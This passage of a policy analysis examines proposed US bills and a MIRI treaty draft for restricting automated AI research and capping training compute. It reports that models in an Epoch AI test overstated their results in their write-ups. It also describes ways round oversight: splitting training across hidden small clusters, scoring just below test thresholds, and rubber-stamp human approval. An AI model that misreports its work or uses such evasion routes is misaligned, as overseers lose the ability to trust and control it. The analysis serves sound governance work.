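The phrase "could lead to" is the vaguest part of the definition. Almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence, including a longer memory or cheaper training. This vagueness matters less if only the six listed traits count, because prosecutors can then largely ignore the phrase and prove one of those traits. If the traits are only examples, developers would have to guess which other abilities might qualify.

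American courts can strike down a criminal law that gives people too little warning or invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that imposed a 15-year minimum sentence on certain armed offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law's definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court struck down the added words because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough. The listed crimes gave them little guidance because they differed so much from one another.

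S. 5493 would make judges' task easier in one respect by giving them a real system to examine. The Court in *Johnson* did not object to laws that require judging how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. But under the bill, judges would have to decide whether a trait of that system could lead to another system that nobody has built. Experts disagree about that, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison could reasonably say that the law gave no usable answer. The recklessness requirement helps only a little, because a person may be aware of a risk without knowing whether it is large enough for the law to apply.

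Hernandez argued in 2025 that a ban on artificial general intelligence should name the features that make catastrophe possible. According to *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary crimes because a mistake there does not end civilisation, but a ban on AGI needs precise thresholds. S. 5493 names features, but it puts no number on "greatly accelerate" and sets no minimum degree for "deceive humans".

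Legislators could define the traits more precisely by tying them to tests. For example, they could ban any system that completes at least 60 per cent of a fixed set of AI research projects without human help. Developers would then know which systems were banned, but they could also train a model to score just below the threshold. A vaguer standard is harder to evade in this way and easier to use in a civil procedure, where a regulator can explain what it expects before anyone risks prison.

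A recklessness standard also gives developers a reason not to look for the traits, since a company that never tested its model can say it was unaware of the risk. Ramakrishnan found the same incentive in tort law, and the possibility of prison makes it stronger. A separate duty to test would reduce the problem.

### Why AI research gets special attention

Most of the listed traits could help someone cause harm directly, but the ability to do AI research is dangerous mainly because it could produce the others faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this use of AI "especially consequential."

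In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what would happen if AI could do all the research that improves AI software. Developers could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress could be especially rapid because improving software does not require building new chip factories.

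Two forces then work against each other. Better AI does research faster, but each further improvement may be harder to find. A simple model shows how they combine. Let R be all the research done so far and S the quality of the software, with

S = R^r

where r measures how much improvement research produces. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the speed of research is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to R^(r−1). When r is 1.2, that growth rate rises by 15 per cent each time total research doubles, so progress keeps accelerating. When r is 0.8, it falls by 13 per cent each time, and progress gradually slows after the initial jump.

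The case for an early ban is much stronger if r is above 1, because regulators would have less and less time to react. Nobody can measure r for fully automated research before such research exists. The model also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, although testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

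Casar posted "Ban RSI", for recursive self-improvement, on 6 November 2026. The day before, METR had published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with a clear goal about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

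If the earlier rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the rate without AI's contribution would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI use therefore made progress between 1.33 and 2 times as fast, so it may not have doubled the speed by itself. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" it, without requiring any particular speed.

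METR's estimate looks close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy uses as a threshold, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. A model can improve quickly at those tasks but slowly at deciding which research questions are worth asking.

Epoch AI tested this more creative part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

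An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions from researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. One training method and two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the tests suggest that AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try or judging whether it had worked.

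This is consistent with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a laboratory considerably by doing only part of its work. If a share a of researchers' work becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a/k]

Suppose programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. Research then becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would only be twice as fast, because people would still do the other half. If AI could also run and analyse experiments, so that it handled 80 per cent of the work at ten times the speed, research would be about 3.6 times as fast. Research speeds up most when people do little of the work, which is also when supervision is weakest.

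### Where programming help becomes forbidden automation

A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code is using AI to do AI research if the code happens to train a model. At the other extreme, an AI system might design, train and adopt its own successor while its developers were asleep. Most of what laboratories do lies between these two cases:

| Activity | What AI does | What people still decide |
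|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Suggests the next few lines | Almost everything |
| Delegated programming | Writes and tests a whole program | What to build and whether to use it |
| Automated tuning | Tries thousands of training settings | The goal and the range of settings |
| Agent-led research | Proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results | Which results to adopt |
| Closed loop | Designs, trains and adopts its successor | Nothing once the process has started |

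The word "automate" does not distinguish these activities well. Automated tuning is routine, and in 2016 the Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one neural network to design others. Their system literally automated part of AI research, but it could do nothing else and posed no danger. A ban on systems that automate any part of AI research would cover such tools, while a ban on systems that automate all of it might not apply until the closed loop was already possible.

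Another difficulty with S. 5493 is that it restricts systems based on what they can do rather than how people use them. Writing a bank's payment software takes much the same skills as writing a training program, so a model good enough to do most of a bank's programming may be illegal even if no AI laboratory ever uses it. A rule about conduct could allow the model but forbid a laboratory to let it run the research process.

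Such a rule could require a person to approve particular decisions, such as every large training run and every change to the methods used to train or monitor the next model. Inspectors could then check the approval records against the computer logs showing when each run began. Engineers could keep using tools to write code, because the law would regulate only who makes the important decisions.

However, approval can become a formality. If agents propose 2,000 changes a day and ten engineers review them, each engineer has about 2.4 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. They may approve nearly everything, which would satisfy the law without giving anyone real control. Requiring engineers to understand each change would be more meaningful but much harder to enforce. Requiring approval only for the most important changes would give people more time, but somebody would have to decide which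 ones were important, and a developer could split a large change into several small ones.

### A flat ban or a power to set limits

Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, dealing only with recursive self-improvement, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it should apply until "we have better control on the situation", so he appears to have a temporary restriction in mind. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493. But that larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason, so the skinny bill would need its own definition.

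Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would also limit AI that does AI research. He responded to S. 5493 by calling for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give a regulator in the Commerce Department more discretion. According to Transformer's article on the strongest AI bills, the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The regulator could also require human oversight. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the draft combines liability for harm with regulation of precursors.

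| | S. 5493 | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Bans systems able to automate or greatly accelerate it | Lets a regulator limit capability growth and require human oversight |
| Who sets the line | Congress, in the statute | Largely the regulator |
| When it would start | The pause would start at once | Most measures would take 18 months |
| Main risk | Bans many useful systems | The regulator acts too late or not at all |

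Giving a regulator the power to set limits suits a field where the evidence changes every few months. The regulator could allow agent-led research while tests showed that agents were poor at inventing new methods, then restrict it when they improved. It could also correct a mistake without waiting for Congress, which would have to amend a flat ban. However, an administration can leave the power unused, which is a concern when the president opposes strict regulation. A flat ban does not depend on officials being willing to act.

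The delay in the SAFE AI Act draft is a serious weakness. At twice the earlier rate of progress, AI would improve as much on well-specified tasks in 18 months as it previously did in three years. Congress could shorten the gap by making a few simple duties apply immediately, such as reporting any large training run that an AI system starts without human approval. The regulator would then have some information when its other powers began.

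Limiting growth could also make alert thresholds like Google DeepMind's more reliable, because a model would be less likely to pass the dangerous level between tests. Such a limit would not forbid any particular research method.

But a developer can measure a model's abilities only after training it, which is too late for the law to prevent the model from improving too fast. A regulator could instead limit increases in training compute, for example by barring any run that uses more than twice the compute of the last model to pass its tests. A developer moving from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would then need four runs, with three rounds of testing between them. If each round took two months, testing would add six months. This limit would work well against sudden increases in compute but badly against better algorithms, which automated researchers would be most likely to produce.

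The evaluators inside companies could help fill this gap. They could see how much of the research AI was doing and ask for new tests when a change in method produced an unexpected improvement. They would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, and enough technical skill to notice when its account of the research was incomplete.

Foreign competition affects both a mandatory pause and limits set by a regulator. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. S. 5493 would have the new department work with the State Department toward a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and the United Kingdom has a parallel superintelligence bill. But the American pause would not wait for other countries to agree. If a foreign developer continued, the United States would have given up the benefits of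 the paused systems and might only have delayed the danger. A regulator could adjust its limits to what foreign developers were doing, but American companies would then have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' progress.

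## A proposed international cap on AI training and research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, draft an agreement meant to bind every country. To prevent human extinction, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Member states would cap the compute used in training, restrict research into better methods, and inspect each other's chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

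### The limits and the reasons for them

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | More than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those caps | More than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of supervision |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Needs registration in a monitored facility |

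In the monitored band, a developer would hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. It could use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the training run in writing before it began. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Countries would have 120 days to register their chip clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The figure also fits the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at half speed perform

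16 × (2 × 10^15) × 50% = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but 10^24 only after two years.

Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the proposed cap on new models by mid-2025. Like Heim and Koessler, Scher and colleagues would rather measure capabilities, and use compute only because developers can estimate it before training starts. They set the cap low because they think one that was too high could be fatal. They also expect better methods to make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than they are today. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

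Nobody would have to scrap existing models, since the public already has copies of many of them. People could keep using them, but the lower cap on further training would prevent developers from improving them much.

### Presumed intent

A treaty that banned only deliberate attempts to build superintelligence would be easy to evade, because a developer could claim another purpose. An earlier treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, solves this problem with a clause under which AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Scher and colleagues kept the clause.

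An inspector who discovered an unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to prove only its size and the lack of permission. This would apply whether the laboratory was trying to forecast the weather or build superintelligence. Most proxy offences have no intent requirement, but this clause keeps one and treats it as met.

The presumed aim matters because both texts let a state take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the limits. States should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but as a last resort they could sabotage a data centre by cyberattack or bomb it. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, but a measurement of compute could serve as evidence of hostile purpose and help justify a military strike.

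Unlike the European Union's AI Act, neither text provides a way to rebut its presumption. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the coalition's Executive Council can then investigate. The country can dispute the facts, for example by showing that the run was smaller than its accuser thought, but the wording does not allow the defence that the run was harmless. A developer with a good purpose must ask beforehand for one of the exemptions available for work such as medicine and self-driving cars.

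The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. Apparently, only a country with a seat could block a finding against itself. The earlier draft gave such decisions to a majority of a 15-member council.

A presumption is fairer when the proved fact makes the presumed one likely. A secret run is more suspicious under a treaty than today, because an honest developer could have asked for permission. But the cap is so low that breaking it is weak evidence of ambition. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s would cost about $560,000, which a university or a small company might spend on an ordinary project. The presumption would also cover a developer that miscounted its compute.

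Both texts also suggest that governments consider making it a crime against humanity for a researcher to deliberately seek superintelligence at humanity's expense. If prosecutors could use the treaty's presumption to prove intent, they could convict someone of one of the gravest crimes in law based on a count of arithmetic operations. A workable treaty would need to rule this out.

### Caps in other proposals

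*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. The four that specify a limit on training include *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

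| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

All four caps have the numerical precision that Hernandez wanted in a ban on artificial general intelligence. But the highest is 1,000 times the lowest, so requiring a precise number does not determine where to set the cap.

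Better methods would also erode any of these caps. If an ability takes C operations to produce today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will drop below a cap of T after

log(C/T) ÷ log(g) years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI argued for the highest figure in a December 2025 analysis. An ability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^24 after about six years at the slowest rate, or after 20 months at the fastest. The choice between the highest and lowest caps may therefore matter less than how quickly officials can revise them.

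Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to lower the compute cap. If a new model matched an older one using a third of the compute, the panel could cut the cap by two-thirds. They would not use such tests to decide directly which models to ban, because a test cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. A fall in the compute needed for known abilities is much easier to measure.

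### Finding hidden chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, enforcing any of these caps involves monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

Known chips are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it produces the same results. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still could not tell what a facility was doing, they could have it switched off. Tracking new chips is feasible because one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need.

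Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

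The agreement would require registration of any cluster of 16 or more H100s, but satellites can reliably detect only clusters of about 10,000 or more. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The coalition would therefore depend heavily on sales records and informants. Whistleblowers could claim asylum for themselves and their families. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year.

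Sales records don't identify the owners of many frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, some of them possibly smuggled.

### The nuclear comparison

Scher and colleagues draw many of their inspection rules from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, decides how closely to watch a site using a measure called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. A country with only 7 kg of plutonium is still subject to inspection, whereas the AI agreement leaves training below 10^22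 FLOP unsupervised.

A fixed amount makes sense for plutonium because a nuclear chain reaction always requires a minimum amount of material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, though better designs can use less. If the requirement fell as fast as the slowest estimate for AI, a bomb that needed 8 kg this year would need 2.7 kg next year and about 100 grams after four years, so inspectors would soon have to account for much smaller amounts.

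A fixed compute cap can work only if people stop finding better methods; otherwise officials have to keep lowering it. The agreement would restrict research and also allow officials to lower the cap. Its technical body would test models from the monitored band to learn how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower the cap for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. But each reduction would affect more harmless projects and require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

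AI models also differ from plutonium in that people can copy them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a finished one can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Inspectors can weigh and seal recovered plutonium, but if a dangerous model leaks, they may never know whether they have recovered every copy.

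The comparison with nuclear arms control is more convincing as evidence about politics, because it shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection when they fear the alternative enough. The Soviet Union and the United States deeply distrusted each other but accepted hundreds of inspections under the START I treaty. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

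The nuclear record is also discouraging by MIRI's own standard. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, an AI agreement that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still end in disaster.

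### Splitting a training run

A developer could avoid registration by splitting a training run among many small clusters. Each cluster trains a copy of the model on different data, and the clusters use the internet to combine what their copies have learned. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish runs spread across several clusters from runs that depend on volunteers' contributions. Both kinds of run make training harder to detect and shut down. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

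The extra cost of dividing a training run among data centres may not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could easily afford to use 20 data centres even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive.

The agreement already prohibits large training runs split across hidden sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original text did too little to detect them. Someone could hide thousands of chips in groups of 16 and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it belonged to anything larger. The paper proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so an unregistered cluster could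 contain only nine H200s. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

MIRI's post goes too far in describing the loophole as closed. Robi Rahman, a MIRI researcher, simulated such runs and found that less than $4 billion of hardware in small clusters could exceed 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers concludes that this cost would not stop those with strong enough reasons to build frontier AI from evading the cap. MIRI expects a secret run on that scale to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

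A training run just over the agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP would be far easier to hide than a much larger one. If splitting the run halved its efficiency, 48 clusters of 16 H100s could reach the cap in about a month, with chips costing $24 million. The resulting model would probably be harmless by today's standards, since Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they consider dangerous. But as methods improved, the number of sites needed to build a dangerous model would fall toward 48.

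Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett warns that a lower limit would make enforcement more intrusive and that a skilled developer might evade traffic monitoring. The political scientist Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, objects that AI compute is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. His objection is overstated while frontier training still depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers, but it would be much harder to answer if ordinary computers were enough.

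### Restricting research

Limits on chips do not stop a developer from finding a better training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- general training methods that would greatly increase a model's abilities or reduce the compute it needs
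- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or evade the caps
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A new office would decide which of this work researchers could continue under monitoring and which they would have to stop. Governments would have to prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The agreement expressly permits work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general abilities.

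The draft on the book's website had no such list of permitted work. It restricted any improvement in the abilities or efficiency of frontier methods, however small, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. A student who made a common training method 2 per cent more efficient would have been doing restricted research. The later text would probably allow this work, but officials would decide how to apply words such as "significantly" and "dramatically".

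Controls on knowledge have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. AI research would be harder to contain because so much of it is already public.

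Enforcement would rely partly on interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make this plausible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A large secret laboratory would have trouble recruiting unnoticed, but three people testing a new idea on ordinary computers might never attract attention.

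AI systems that do research pose a further problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence, so their proposal would let people keep running them. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI had considerably accelerated research at Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do their work. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people asked existing models to do.

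### The cost to harmless work

Most people who adapt existing models would notice little change. A hospital that trained a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical text would use

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

which is far below the level that needs approval. People who build new models would bear more of the burden, even if their models were small. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines, for example, took 13 times the compute at which approval becomes necessary, so its developer would need the consent of both inspectors.

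Either inspector could refuse approval, and the agreement sets no deadline for a decision. An American company with a harmless translation model would need a Chinese official's approval, and vice versa. During a trade dispute, each government could hurt the other's industry by withholding approval. The earlier draft treated 30 days of silence as approval, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

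The chip restrictions would also stop engineers from designing AI chips that use less electricity. Scher and colleagues restrict this work because an efficient data centre is easier to hide, but the restrictions would also prevent every lawful data centre from saving electricity with such chips.

A cluster of 16 chips, the proposed limit, would need about 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Governments could safely allow larger clusters if the research restrictions stopped most progress in training efficiency. But if the compute needed for the same ability kept falling threefold each year, then after four years a 16-chip cluster could train an equally capable model in about two and a half years.

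Critics may also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think superintelligence would be worse, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. But the surveillance would begin immediately, to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

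Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify these burdens. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of researchers at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. Even if the 10 per cent estimate is right, the case for the agreement also depends on how much of the risk it would remove. If a government cheated without being caught, law-abiding developers would have stopped while its secret project continued with less outside scrutiny than any laboratory has today.
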